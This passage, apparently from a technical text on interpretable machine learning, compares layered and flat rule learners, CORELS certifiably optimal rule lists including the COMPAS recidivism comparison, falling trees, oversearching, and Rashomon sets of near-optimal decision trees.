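A short description is useful only if an algorithm can find it. Each rule in a flat rule set predicts the final decision, so the algorithm can check it directly against the training records. Those records have no labels for the intermediate concepts in a layered set. For example, a bank's files record whether each borrower repaid, but not who had a "stable income" in the sense that would make the other rules simplest. The algorithm has to work out how to define the concept and how to use it at the same time.

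Researchers call this task *constructive induction* or *predicate invention*. According to Beck and Fürnkranz, it has received surprisingly little attention since the classical work of the 1980s and 1990s. One early approach is to search a finished rule set for conditions that often occur together. If twenty of the bank's rules contain "job and mortgage", the program defines a new concept that replaces the combination in all twenty. This shortens the rules without changing the decisions.

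Other early systems, such as Duce from 1987, invent concepts while learning the rules. In a more recent method, the user supplies templates for the form new concepts may take. This can work with very few training examples, but somebody has to know in advance which templates are useful.

Most of the recent experiments start with no templates. The algorithm gets a network of "and" and "or" nodes and learns which to connect, or it builds larger formulas from smaller ones. Any node between the features and the final answer counts as an intermediate concept, whether or not it matches anything a person would recognize.

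### Deep and shallow networks with the same training

To test whether layered rules are easier to learn than flat ones, Beck and Fürnkranz trained both kinds with the same simple algorithm. No strong algorithm for layered rules existed in 2021, so they would have learned little about layering itself by comparing the best learner of each kind.

The networks alternate between "and" layers and "or" layers. An "and" node holds if all the inputs connected to it hold, and an "or" node holds if at least one of them does. Each connection is either on or off. The shallow network has one hidden layer of 20 "and" nodes that feed into a final "or", which makes it a flat set of up to 20 rules. The deep networks have three or five hidden layers that narrow toward the output. The largest has layers of 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 nodes.

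Training starts from random connections and a batch of 50 examples. The algorithm tries switching each connection on or off and keeps the one change that most improves accuracy on the batch. It repeats this until no single change helps, then moves on to the next batch. After five passes through the data, it returns to the best network found and makes a last round of changes using all the training examples.

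Each of the 20 artificial datasets contains all 1,024 profiles of ten yes-or-no features, with labels from a randomly generated deep network. A flat set of at most 20 rules can reproduce each dataset's labels exactly, so the shallow network could in principle have learned all the labels. Beck and Fürnkranz trained on half the profiles, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They also ran two standard algorithms, the rule learner Ripper and the decision-tree learner CART, and repeated the comparison on nine real datasets. The table gives mean accuracies.

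| Model | 20 artificial datasets | 9 real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow network | 0.939 | 0.903 |
| Deep network, three hidden layers | 0.950 | 0.907 |
| Deep network, five hidden layers | 0.947 | 0.911 |
| Ripper | 0.959 | 0.910 |
| CART | 0.964 | 0.922 |

One of the deep networks beat the shallow one on 16 of the 20 artificial datasets. The difference from the shallow network was statistically significant at the 95% level for the three-layer network and at the 90% level for the five-layer network. The deep networks also reached a given accuracy after fewer batches. On the real data, a deep network was the best of the three on seven datasets, and the shallow one was best on a chess endgame and on tic-tac-toe.

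These differences are small, and the setup somewhat favored the deep networks. The artificial labels came from networks with the same layer sizes as the five-layer learner. The deep networks also had more connections to adjust, 914 and 1,322, compared with 420 for the shallow network. But size alone probably does not explain their lead, because in preliminary tests shallow networks with up to 500 rules did no better than the one with 20.

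Depth made less difference than the quality of the search. Ripper and CART don't invent concepts, yet both did better on average than the deep networks on data that a deep network had generated. Both took less than a second per dataset, while the deep networks took up to three minutes. Results were more mixed on the nine real datasets, where CART had the best or joint best accuracy on five, the five-layer network on three and Ripper on two.

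Later work on the same 20 artificial datasets suggests the same. *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* used an exact solver to look for the best flat set of up to 20 rules. With a limit of six minutes per run, the flat sets had a mean accuracy of 99.6%. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because each run trained on 90% of the profiles instead of half, but it shows that flat rules can fit these datasets almost perfectly if the search is good enough. The layers may mainly have helped a weak search get past bad starting points. Beck and Fürnkranz similarly suggest that a deep network offers several routes to a correct prediction and that one change near the output can alter many rules at once.

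They also tried to read what the networks had learned on a dataset where the deep networks had beaten Ripper. After simplifying the three-layer network by hand, they found that its last two layers did nothing, so it was a flat rule set that was harder to recognize as one. The five-layer network did use its depth, but sometimes to no purpose. For example, it combined the concept "*h* but not *e*" with two others in an "and" node, then combined the result with further concepts in an "or" node, which gave "*h* but not *e*" again. This network was the hardest to read, but it was also the most faithful model, recovering five of the 16 rules in the flat form of the true concept, more than the other two networks.

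A shorter description can also require the algorithm to make more correct choices. For one of the artificial concepts, the flat form needs 23 "and" and "or" operations and the nested form needs only 11. But the algorithm has to set at least 215 connections correctly to learn the nested form, compared with 189 for the flat one, because it has no advance information about which connections it can leave out.

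### Learning to recognize a pair

Beck and colleagues used poker hands to test whether an algorithm would discover the nested description of a pair by itself. On a version of a standard poker dataset where the task is just to decide whether a hand contains a pair, Ripper's accuracy stays at only about 70% because it cannot generalize to pairs missing from its training data.

Beck and colleagues' algorithm starts with single conditions, such as "card 1 is a six", and combines them into larger formulas over ten generations. In each generation, it joins every formula to a partner, once with "and" and once with "or", and keeps the 100 formulas with the highest scores. Normally it picks the partner from a small random sample, but in an *exhaustive* generation it tries every possible partner. They tested the algorithm with zero, one or two exhaustive generations at the start and measured the share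 of pairs that the final formula covered, averaged over ten runs.

| Exhaustive generations | 2 cards, 2 ranks | 3 cards, 4 ranks | 4 cards, 6 ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 74.0% | 39.3% |
| One | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Two | 100% | 98.8% | 63.0% |

One exhaustive generation guarantees that the algorithm at least evaluates every useful combination of two conditions. A second exhaustive generation worsened the results for the larger hands, because many high-scoring near-duplicates filled the 100 places and displaced formulas for other pairs.

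With four cards, all the models were flat. The algorithm could build the nested description with 48 conditions, but it kept listing pairs one by one, probably because of how it scores formulas. "Cards 1 and 2 are both sixes" is always right when it applies, so it gets a high score. "Card 1 or card 2 is a six" is a poor predictor of whether the hand has a pair. It becomes useful only when combined with a second formula of the same kind, and the algorithm may discard it before that happens. Any method that judges intermediate concepts by how well they predict the final answer will tend to have this problem.

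A final experiment tested whether nested rules generalize better. This time only pairs of sixes counted, and Beck and colleagues left one of the six possible position pairs, cards 1 and 4, out of the training data. A flat learner such as Ripper lists the five combinations it has seen and misses the sixth. The new algorithm also missed it when run with zero or one exhaustive generations.

With two exhaustive generations, the algorithm found formulas such as "card 1 or card 2 is a six, and card 3 or card 4 is a six", which covers the missing combination and three of the others. Between 13% and 31% of the formulas covered the missing combination, but the highest-scoring formula in the second generation did not. It required a six among cards 1 and 4 and another among cards 2 and 3, which fits more of the training hands. Nothing in the training data favored a formula that included the missing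 combination over one that left it out.

Anyone who knows poker can see that the sixth combination should count, but a bank often has no such knowledge about its borrowers. If its files contain no borrowers with a certain combination of features, a nested rule may still approve or refuse a new applicant with that combination because it fits a broader pattern. The decision could be right, but an auditor would want to know that no past case with that combination supports it. In a flat set, each approved combination has its own rule, and the auditor can look up the cases behind it.

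### Learning one layer at a time

Another way to find intermediate concepts is to train the layers in sequence. Jung (2020), in *Layerwise Training of Deep Rule-Based Networks Using Stacking*, had the rules in one layer predict the final class and passed their predictions to the next layer as features. The thesis compares several methods for making the rules in a layer differ, since identical rules would give the next layer nothing to combine. None of the methods made the network significantly more accurate, and two layers were often enough for relatively good results.

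*Layerwise Learning of Mixed Conjunctive and Disjunctive Rule Sets* (2023), by the three researchers behind the poker study, had more success. Its algorithm, CORD, alternates layers of "and" rules with layers of "or" rules. Any ordinary rule learner can train a layer, and its rules become the input features for the next layer.

Most rule learners produce only "and" rules, but swapping the two classes and negating the features lets them produce "or" rules too. For example, "refuse if the applicant has no job and no guarantor" is the same rule as "approve if the applicant has a job or a guarantor".

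On real benchmark data, CORD outperformed leading learners restricted to either of the two forms. The best results typically came from networks with many general concepts in the early layers and more specific combinations of them in later ones. Fürnkranz is more cautious in his undated seminar slides, *Towards Deep and Interpretable Rule Learning*, reporting that CORD does better than both alternatives on most datasets but not all. Adding layers to its default three brought modest, inconsistent improvements, even after careful tuning. He concludes that "there is no convincing evidence yet" that deep rule networks outperform shallow ones.

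He also reports how long flat rule sets can get when accuracy is the only goal. LORD, a flat learner from the same group, looks for the best rule for each training example. It is more accurate than Ripper, but on one dataset it produced 1.6 million rules. Each rule can explain a decision, but nobody could check them all. Shorter layered rules would be most valuable in cases like this, if an algorithm could find them.

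Beck, Fürnkranz and Huynh (2025), in *On the Potential of Deep Symbolic Models for Classification Problems*, used logic-minimization algorithms to compute the smallest flat and the smallest deep formula for artificial problems, so the comparison of length did not depend on a learning algorithm. Deep formulas were noticeably smaller under some conditions, which depended on the number of features and training examples. Beck and colleagues also compared the accuracy of flat and deep models with the same maximum complexity, and took the results as encouragement to develop algorithms for layered rules of limited size. They still describe the benefit of learned intermediate concepts as uncertain for rules and decision trees, in contrast to neural networks.

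Exact solvers are one candidate for such algorithms. Seidl describes a method that fixes the number and size of the layers and represents each possible connection by a yes-or-no variable. Every training example becomes a constraint on these variables, and a SAT solver looks for connections that satisfy all the constraints. The builder has full control over the structure of the network, but a solution need not contain sensible concepts. Seidl illustrates the method with four training examples and the seven-condition formula from above. The formula classifies all four examples correctly, but so does the single rule "*f* and *g*". Seidl lists finding smaller networks as part of the ongoing work.

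### Concepts without names

These benchmarks measure accuracy, training time, and the number of rules or conditions. None of them tests whether a person understands the concepts that the algorithms invent. The artificial datasets could not be used for such a test, because their features are the letters *a* to *j*, and combinations of these letters have no meaning.

Invented concepts also have no names. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) prints the rules that a neural method learned from a dataset of car evaluations. Its concepts have labels such as conj_0 and conj_1, and the features are numbered too. conj_1 has five alternative definitions with three to five conditions each, while conj_12 only means that feature 20 is absent. Someone who knows about cars might name some of these concepts after looking up the features, but others may not match anything that has a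 name.

An algorithm can also lose a concept that was present in the data. *Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators* (2024) tests whether its method can recover known rules from data generated with them. One rule required feature 1 or feature 2, together with feature 4 and the absence of feature 3. The method returned two flat rules, one for feature 1 and one for feature 2. Together they are logically equivalent to the original, so the test counts as a success, but they no longer group features 1 and 2 into one concept. If those features were a long-term job and a permanent contract, the lost concept would be the bank's "stable income".

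In the poker experiments, the researchers supplied "pair" as a label, so the results don't show that an algorithm can discover the idea. The algorithm invented fragments such as "card 1 or card 4 is a six", which card players have no word for. A more demanding test would supply labels only for harder hands, such as two pairs and a full house, and check whether the algorithm defined a pair as an intermediate concept and used it in the rules for both.

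Fürnkranz accepts that shorter rules may not be easier to understand, and the second of the two title pages in his slides adds a question mark after the word "interpretable". To explain one parity decision with the flat set, a person needs only the one rule that applies, but with the layered set they must first understand every intermediate concept.

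## Constraining the search for rules

In the experiments with deep and shallow rule networks, a better search improved accuracy more than extra layers did. Most rule learners, including the tree learners CART and C4.5, search greedily, always taking the next step that looks best. Greedy search is fast, but it can miss the best model, which may begin with a step that looks useless.

Suppose half of a bank's borrowers have a steady job and half have a mortgage, independently of each other. Borrowers with both or neither repay, and borrowers with only one of the two default. Half of those with a job repay, and so do half of those without, so testing for a job alone does not help predict repayment, and neither does testing for a mortgage alone. A greedy learner will choose any feature with a slight accidental link to repayment over either of these, although a tree that tests both would always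 be right. The poker algorithm discarded "card 1 or card 2 is a six" for much the same reason.

Greedy search also doesn't measure how far its result falls short of the best possible list. If a greedy list is right in 65% of cases, neither the bank nor an auditor can tell whether another list of the same length would reach 66% or 80%. An exact search can determine this, but only within limits that someone sets in advance, such as which conditions a rule may use and the penalty for each additional rule.

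### Finding the best list and proving it

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, an exact method for learning decision lists. CORELS starts from a fixed set of candidate rules, which another program collects from the data beforehand. In the main experiment, the set held about 122 candidates, each with one or two conditions. CORELS gives each rule the conclusion that is right for most of the training cases that rule decides, so it only has to choose the rules and their order. With 122 candidates, there are about 1.8 million possible ordered lists of three rules and 25 billion of five.

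Each list gets a score, and lower is better:

score = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Each rule except the default at the end of the list adds a penalty of λ. With λ = 0.01, an additional rule must correct at least 1% of the training cases to offset its penalty.

CORELS builds lists from the top down and uses a *lower bound*, a score that no completion of a partial list can beat. The first rule that applies to a case decides it, which makes long lists hard to read but also means that later rules cannot correct earlier mistakes. The bound therefore includes only the errors of the opening rules, since the rest of the list might make none.

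Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per rule and the best complete list so far scores 0.32. CORELS then reaches an opening of three rules that by themselves misclassify 30% of all training cases. Any list that begins this way scores at least 0.30 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.33, which is worse than 0.32, so CORELS discards the opening and every list that begins with it. With 122 candidate rules, that removes 119 lists of four rules, 14,042 lists of five, and so on, without evaluating any of them.

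A slightly better opening may still not be worth extending. If the three rules misclassify 28.5% of cases, the bound is 0.315, so the list that stops there might be a new best. But a fourth rule would raise the bound to 0.325, which is too high to beat the current best, so CORELS evaluates the three-rule list and does not extend it.

Other shortcuts use the data more directly. The same three rules can appear in six orders, but all six leave the same cases for the rest of the list, so CORELS needs to extend only the order with the fewest errors. If two people have identical features but different outcomes, every list gets one of them wrong, so CORELS also adds these unavoidable errors to the bound. Runs on a data set of criminal defendants took about a minute with this last step, but without it they took more than two hours and exhausted about 250 gigabytes of memory before finishing.

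The search ends when CORELS has evaluated or ruled out every possible list. The best list it has found is then provably optimal, and Angelino and colleagues call this guarantee a *certificate of optimality*. Finding the best list usually takes much less time than proving it is the best. The table shows average times for one task, predicting whether New York police would find a weapon on a person they frisked or searched, with 46 candidate rules.

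| Penalty per rule | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Time to finish the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 27 minutes |

Raising the penalty for each rule makes the list shorter and easier to read. It also speeds up the proof that the list is optimal, because CORELS can discard long openings sooner.

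### A certified list beside a commercial risk score

The data on defendants come from ProPublica, a news organization that investigated COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Angelino and colleagues used records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, and tried to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. With a penalty of 0.005, CORELS typically returned this list:

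1. If aged 18–20 and male, predict yes.
2. Else if aged 21–22 with two or three prior convictions, predict yes.
3. Else if more than three prior convictions, predict yes.
4. Else predict no.

Over ten test sets, lists of this kind were right in 66.5% of cases on average, and COMPAS in 66.0%. Results varied by almost two points from one test set to the next, so the half-point difference doesn't show that either is more accurate. Predicting "no" for everyone would be right about 54% of the time, so neither figure is impressive. But the list needs only three facts, while COMPAS needs answers to more than 130 questions, including whether a defendant's parents separated. Random forests and seven other learning methods were not more accurate by a statistically significant margin.

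The certificate proves that no list made from these candidate rules has a better score on the training records at this penalty. This can be useful in a dispute where a vendor argues that only a black box is accurate enough. A court can compare the black box with the best list of a stated kind, and nobody can object that a cleverer search would have found a much better list.

It does not establish that the list is sensible. The list predicts a new charge for a woman of 21 with two prior convictions, but not for a woman of 20 with the same record, because the first rule covers only men and the second starts at 21. The score does not penalize such a gap. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior convictions, CORELS returned a list without the gap. That list predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three prior convictions and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy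 was again comparable to that of COMPAS.

The proof also depends on choices people made before the search. Angelino and colleagues replaced ProPublica's three age bands with five finer ones and capped each rule at two conditions. A better list might exist outside these limits. For this reason, Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, object to collecting candidate rules in advance. They instead train flat rule sets as a small neural network, which avoids the restriction but gives no such proof.

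Another assumption is that the labels are sound. The records show who was charged with a new crime, which may differ from who committed one. If police watch one neighborhood more closely than another, the labels will reflect that, and CORELS will fit them just as closely.

An optimal rule list can also be unfair. CORELS and COMPAS both gave false alarms much more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and both missed white reoffenders more often than Black ones. CORELS did not use race in its list, even when the candidate rules included it. But Black defendants in the data were on average younger than white defendants and had more past crimes (4.4 compared with 2.6), so rules about age and criminal record affect the two groups differently. A builder who wants to limit such differences has to add that requirement to the search. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) does this by building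 on CORELS.

All three rules in the list above have the same conclusion, so their order makes no difference and the list is a flat rule set. This was common with high penalties per rule. With a lower penalty and more location features, one weapon-prediction list had a rule for housing-authority sites that predicts no, followed by a rule for Manhattan that predicts yes. The Manhattan rule covers only people outside housing-authority sites, so a reader has to take the order into account. In these examples, a high penalty made the lists flat as well as short, although CORELS has no explicit preference for flat models.

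### Optimal trees and their limits

Each test in a decision tree splits the cases into two groups, which an exact search algorithm can then handle separately. The same group often comes up more than once. For example, testing for a job and then a mortgage leads to the same applicants as testing in the opposite order. *Dynamic programming* stores the best subtree for each group and reuses it.

The number of groups still grows quickly. A formula in Tu and Fan's *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) shows that 100 yes-or-no features can produce up to 1.3 million groups in trees of depth 3 and 2.5 billion in trees of depth 5. Pruning removes many of them, but each additional level requires much more computation. There also tend to be more features than columns, because exact solvers usually need yes-or-no inputs. A column such as income becomes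 one feature for each threshold the tree may use.

Tu and Fan reduce the work by merging training records that are identical in every feature under consideration and giving each merged record a weight. With ten yes-or-no features and two outcomes, there can be at most 2,048 different records, even if the bank has a million borrowers. Merging does not change which tree is best, so the certificate remains valid. In tests on five data sets, merging made an existing exact solver up to 121 times faster.

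Their other step is to solve the problem for a small set of candidate features, keep the ones the best tree uses, replace the rest and solve again. Each round's tree is optimal for that round's features, but the best features may never be in the set together. In experiments with a 600-second limit and depths from 2 to 7, this method still returned trees at depths where solvers that considered every feature ran out of time or memory. An auditor who receives an "optimal" tree should therefore ask which features the solver chose from.

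SPLIT, a method Tu and Fan describe, searches exactly for the upper part of a decision tree and fills in the lower levels greedily. Researchers also look for all the trees that score almost as well as the best one, and *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) reports faster ways to do this as the number of features and the depth of the trees increase. For rule lists, *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) extends CORELS to models that pass some cases to a black box, with a certificate for the readable part only.

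### Constraints that a reader can check

A limit on depth is the easiest constraint to verify. In a tree of depth 3, no decision depends on more than three answers, and the whole model has at most eight rules. A letter can therefore easily give each applicant a sufficient reason with three conditions or fewer. Limiting the length of each rule in a list, but not the number of rules, doesn't guarantee such short reasons, because a decision near the bottom also depends on all the rules above it.

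A *monotone* constraint fixes the direction of a feature's effect. A lender might use one to require that a missed payment never helps an applicant whose other features stay the same. The bank's three learned rules violate that constraint. An applicant whose only feature is a guarantor goes to the loan officer, while one with a guarantor and a missed payment gets the loan under rule 3. The old files may well contain this pattern, perhaps because loan officers looked more closely at applicants with missed payments and lent only to the strongest, but it is hard to defend as a policy.

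For models with two outcomes, a builder can guarantee that a factor such as a missed payment affects decisions only in the right direction by restricting the conditions each rule may contain. Approval rules may require the absence of a missed payment but never its presence, and refusal rules the reverse. A missed payment can then only stop approval rules from applying or make refusal rules apply. The guarantee holds for flat sets, decision lists and weighted votes. If a line of a list refuses an applicant without a missed payment, no approval rule above it applied, and a missed payment cannot make one apply, so the applicant would still be refused. An auditor can therefore check this property one rule at a time, even in a layered model whose individual decisions are hard to explain. This is stricter than necessary, since some lists have the right direction overall even though one of their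 rules violates the restriction.

*Falling* constraints apply to risk rather than to single features. In a falling rule list, the share of cases with the bad outcome never rises from one line to the next. If 20% of the borrowers covered by the third line defaulted, every later group has a default rate of 20% or less, so a loan officer looking only for riskier groups can stop reading there. In an ordinary decision list, the riskiest group could be on line 30.

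### Falling trees

A falling list's weakness is that it has only one path. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) extends the constraint to trees. The *risk* of an end point is the share of its training cases with the bad outcome. Whenever a test sends some cases straight to an end point and the others on to further tests, the risk at that end point must be at least as high as at any end point the others can reach. If both answers lead to further tests, the constraint sets no order between the risks on the two sides.

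A tree that branches fully, with all its end points on the lowest level, therefore satisfies the constraint whatever its risks are. To keep the constraint meaningful, Babbar and colleagues penalize branching. Their score is the error rate plus a penalty for each test whose two answers both lead to further tests. A penalty of 0 allows full trees, and a penalty of 1 in effect forces the tree to be a list. At 0.01, the setting in most of their experiments, a branch has to reduce the error by one percentage point to be worth adding. The score does not penalize length, so they also limit the depth and require each end point to cover a minimum share of the training data.

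The constraint also speeds up the search. Suppose a path has passed an end point with a risk of 40%, and the algorithm is considering a test that would create a group with a risk of 45%. A group's risk is an average over the end points below it, so at least one of them would have a risk of 45% or more, and the tree could not be falling. The algorithm therefore drops the test without exploring further. This shortened the running time on every data set, including from 63 to 38 minutes on credit data from the scoring company FICO. Earlier algorithms for falling lists could not guarantee the best list. The new algorithm is exact except for a rounding step in how it stores partial results, which had little effect in experiments.

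Babbar and colleagues ran the method on 21 or 22 public data sets, depending on the comparison. They averaged the results over all trees scoring within 1% of the best and over five splits into training and test data. Six of the data sets illustrate the results. "Tests" is the average number of tests needed to decide a case that really has the outcome in question.

| Data set | Falling list: error, tests | Falling tree: error, tests | Unrestricted tree: error, tests |
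|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 34.9%, 3.1 | 33.1%, 3.0 | 33.0%, 2.7 |
| Recidivism (US Justice Department) | 31.1%, 2.5 | 30.5%, 2.8 | 30.4%, 2.3 |
| Income (Adult) | 29.0%, 2.4 | 20.4%, 3.4 | 22.7%, 2.9 |
| Coupons for bars | 31.7%, 2.0 | 29.9%, 2.8 | 28.1%, 3.7 |
| Coupons for coffee houses | 34.1%, 2.5 | 30.0%, 3.4 | 29.5%, 3.5 |
| Mushrooms | 5.3%, 1.4 | 3.0%, 2.5 | 0.7%, 3.6 |

Falling trees had a lower error than falling lists on 18 of 21 data sets, but lists needed fewer tests on 20 of the 21. Each missed fewer positive cases than the other on ten data sets, and they tied on one.

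The unrestricted trees come from TreeFARMS, an exact method without the falling constraint. They had a lower error on 15 of 22 data sets, while falling trees needed fewer tests for positive cases on 16. TreeFARMS also penalizes end points instead of branches, which may account for part of this difference and could explain why the unrestricted trees did worse on the income data.

A cleaner comparison runs the same algorithm with and without the constraint. With the constraint, the trees missed fewer positive cases on 18 of 21 data sets, and their overall error was similar. But both sets of trees had to come within 1% of the best *falling* tree, so any better tree that the constraint excludes is averaged with what can be hundreds of thousands of others. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much worse the single best tree is under the constraint.

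Babbar and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care. Trees with no branches were right in 66% of test cases, trees with one or three branches in 69%, and a tree with two branches in 71%. To train them, the researchers discarded most of the survivors' records so that deaths made up half the data instead of about 10%. The order of the risks is still valid, but the percentages at the trees' end points overstate a patient's chance of dying. A risk of 60% in the balanced data corresponds to about 15% among all the patients. A doctor can use such a tree to decide whom to see first, but would need to convert the percentages before telling a family the risk.

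The order of risk holds only along a single path. If the first test sends two patients to different branches, the one who reaches an end point sooner may be at lower risk than the other. This can't happen in a falling list, so each added branch weakens the guarantee to gain accuracy.

### What simplicity costs in accuracy

Ferry and colleagues describe the trade-off between accuracy and transparency as contested, with some critics calling it a myth. The loss of accuracy in these experiments ranged from nothing measurable to several percentage points.

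Constraining the rules did not measurably reduce accuracy for the Florida defendants. Angelino and colleagues say that current justice data do not support highly accurate predictions, and a complex model can improve little on a simple one when the features contain so little information. On the mushroom data, where near-perfect prediction is possible, the error rose from 0.7% for unrestricted trees to 3.0% for falling trees and 5.3% for falling lists.

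On the intensive-care data, XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, reached 73% with the same yes-or-no features as the falling trees, two points above the best of them. It reached 78% with the original continuous measurements. By this rough comparison, turning blood pressure and similar measurements into a few yes-or-no questions lowered performance more than requiring a single readable tree did. A hospital that wants a more accurate tree might gain more from better thresholds than from a more permissive model.

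Which method is better sometimes depends on which errors matter. On the New York weapon data, logistic regression and two other methods found a larger share of the weapons than CORELS did, but they also flagged more people who had no weapon. Qiao and colleagues report that their flat rule sets performed comparably to random forests and neural networks, so rules can be accurate without exact search.

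### When more search makes rules worse

An older objection to exact search is that searching more extensively for rules can lower accuracy on new cases. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995) found this in many of the real-world domains they studied in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*. They noted that it especially matters for methods that prune without risk of discarding the best result, and so reach the same result as an exhaustive search. CORELS also prunes this way.

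A learner that searches more rules can end up choosing a worse one by chance, an effect known as *oversearching*. Suppose that borrowers are as likely to repay as not, and that a rule covering ten of them has no real connection with repayment. The probability that all ten repaid is 1 in 1,024. A greedy learner that tests a hundred such rules will probably find none with a perfect record. A learner that tests 100,000 will find about 98, and may choose one of them over a sound rule that is right 90% of the time.

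Quinlan and Cameron-Jones proposed starting with a greedy search and widening it in stages until a stopping criterion is met. This often gave more accurate rules than either greedy search or a moderately wide *beam search*, which keeps several promising candidates at each step instead of one. The layers in "layered search", their name for the method, are stages of the search, and the rules it produces need not be layered.

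The earlier experiments on over-searching used only one formula for scoring candidate rules and no truly exhaustive search. Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Over-Searching Phenomenon in Inductive Rule Learning*, tried nine formulas on 22 data sets, with searches ranging from greedy to exhaustive. Their learner finds one rule at a time, removes the cases that rule covers and continues with the rest, which produces a decision list.

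More search improved accuracy with simple formulas such as *precision*, the share of covered cases for which the rule is right. It reduced accuracy with more complex formulas, which generally worked well in greedy search. Janssen and Fürnkranz's explanation is that greedy search uses the formula to find unfinished rules that could become good, while exhaustive search uses it only to evaluate finished rules. They recommend a separate formula for each purpose.

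The choice of formula could also matter more than the amount of search. Average accuracy with one of the complex formulas, a weighted balance of correct and incorrect coverage, declined as the search widened but stayed at or above 80%. The odds ratio, a simple formula, gave better accuracy as the search widened, but the average stayed below 79%.

Unlike these learners, CORELS scores complete lists, so it never has to guess how good an unfinished rule will become. It also penalizes every rule. Both differences should protect it from fitting chance patterns. In the recidivism experiment, with 6,217 training records and a penalty of 0.005, removing any rule from the best list must add at least 32 errors, or the shorter list would score better. A rule that only fits a chance pattern in ten records therefore cannot be in the best list. Accuracy was at most about one percentage point higher on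 the training data than on new data.

This protection depends on the penalty, which a person chooses. With smaller penalties, Angelino and colleagues saw longer lists that varied more between training sets, a sign that the search was beginning to fit chance patterns in the sample. Their data sets also had thousands of records and at most a few dozen features, so chance patterns were less likely to mislead the search than in a hospital study with 200 patients and 500 measurements.

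The evidence so far suggests that exact search with a reasonable penalty does little harm to accuracy but often improves it little. CORELS matched the accuracy of greedy learners on the recidivism data, and Schwartz and colleagues found that neither exact nor greedy methods were consistently better for trees that may defer. To test directly whether penalized search avoids oversearching, researchers would have to keep the score and the penalty fixed, stop the search at different points, and compare the resulting lists on new cases.

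## Choosing among rule models that score almost equally well

An exact search returns the best model, but the runner-up may make only a few more errors and still decide some cases differently. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the *Rashomon effect* in 2001, after a 1950 film by Akira Kurosawa in which several witnesses give believable but incompatible accounts of one crime. The *Rashomon set* contains all models of a given kind whose score is within a chosen margin of the best one. For decision trees up to a fixed depth, the usual definition is:

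Rashomon set = all trees T with score(T) ≤ (1 + ε) × score(best tree)

Here ε is the margin. As in CORELS, the score is the error rate plus a penalty, here λ for each leaf of the tree. If the best score is 0.20 and the margin is 5%, the set includes every tree with a score of 0.21 or less.

Suppose λ is 0.01 and the bank's best tree has four end points and misclassifies 16% of the old files. Its score is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. The set also includes trees with four end points and error rates up to 17%, and trees with three end points and error rates up to 18%. If the bank has 10,000 files, one percentage point is 100 borrowers.

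### Why the set is often so large

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of possible trees of depth 4 or less at more than 9 × 10²⁰ for ten yes-or-no features. Only a tiny fraction score well, but that can still be many trees. On the Florida defendants' records, with a penalty of 0.005 and a margin of 15%, the Rashomon set contained about 10¹² trees.

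*REALITrees* (Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) notes from earlier work that noisy outcomes make the set of nearly equal models larger. Part of the reason is that a percentage margin allows more errors when the best score is higher. A 5% margin allows ten additional errors in 10,000 files when the best tree scores 0.02, and a hundred when it scores 0.20. Overlap between features also makes the set larger. If older applicants have usually been in their jobs longer, a test for age can often replace a test for time in the job with little effect on the score.

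The size of a set is hard to predict. In *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, a margin of 13% produced a million trees on one medical data set, while another required a margin of 16% to produce ten.

Many of these trees are the same model written differently. If a bank approves everyone who has both a job and a mortgage, one tree can test for the job first and another for the mortgage first, and they will always give the same decisions. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, counted such duplicates. On the Florida data, the set had 12,785 trees on average but only 2,135 distinct models. On survey data about shopping coupons, 666 trees represented only 55 distinct models.

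*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) showed that the method used to remove duplicates for these counts can take exponential time, and that it can misjudge whether two trees are equivalent unless two conditions hold. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster method. Its program keeps a list of test profiles on which no two retained trees give all the same answers. A new tree needs a full comparison only with the retained tree whose answers it matches, if there is one. If the two differ on some other profile, the program keeps both and adds that profile to the list.

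### Computing the set

TreeFARMS, which Xin and colleagues built on an exact search for the single best tree, was the first method to list the whole set of near-optimal sparse trees. It finds the best score, calculates the threshold from it, and searches again with the same kind of lower bounds that CORELS uses for lists. In the second search, it keeps any partial tree that could be completed to meet the threshold, even if no completion could beat the best tree, and discards the rest. It uses dynamic programming to store all the useful subtrees for each group of cases, bundling them by score to save memory.

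Randomly generating trees finds few of those that score almost as well as the best one. On an artificial data set of only 169 records, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees within 10% of the best in 46 seconds, while a Bayesian sampling method found 488 distinct trees in the same time. Most of the trees from the sampling methods that Xin and colleagues tried were not good enough to belong to the near-best set.

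TreeFARMS needs a margin set in advance and returns the trees in no useful order, so the best trees may be missing if someone stops it early. SORTeD, published in November 2025, produces trees from best to worst, so a user can stop after the top thousand.

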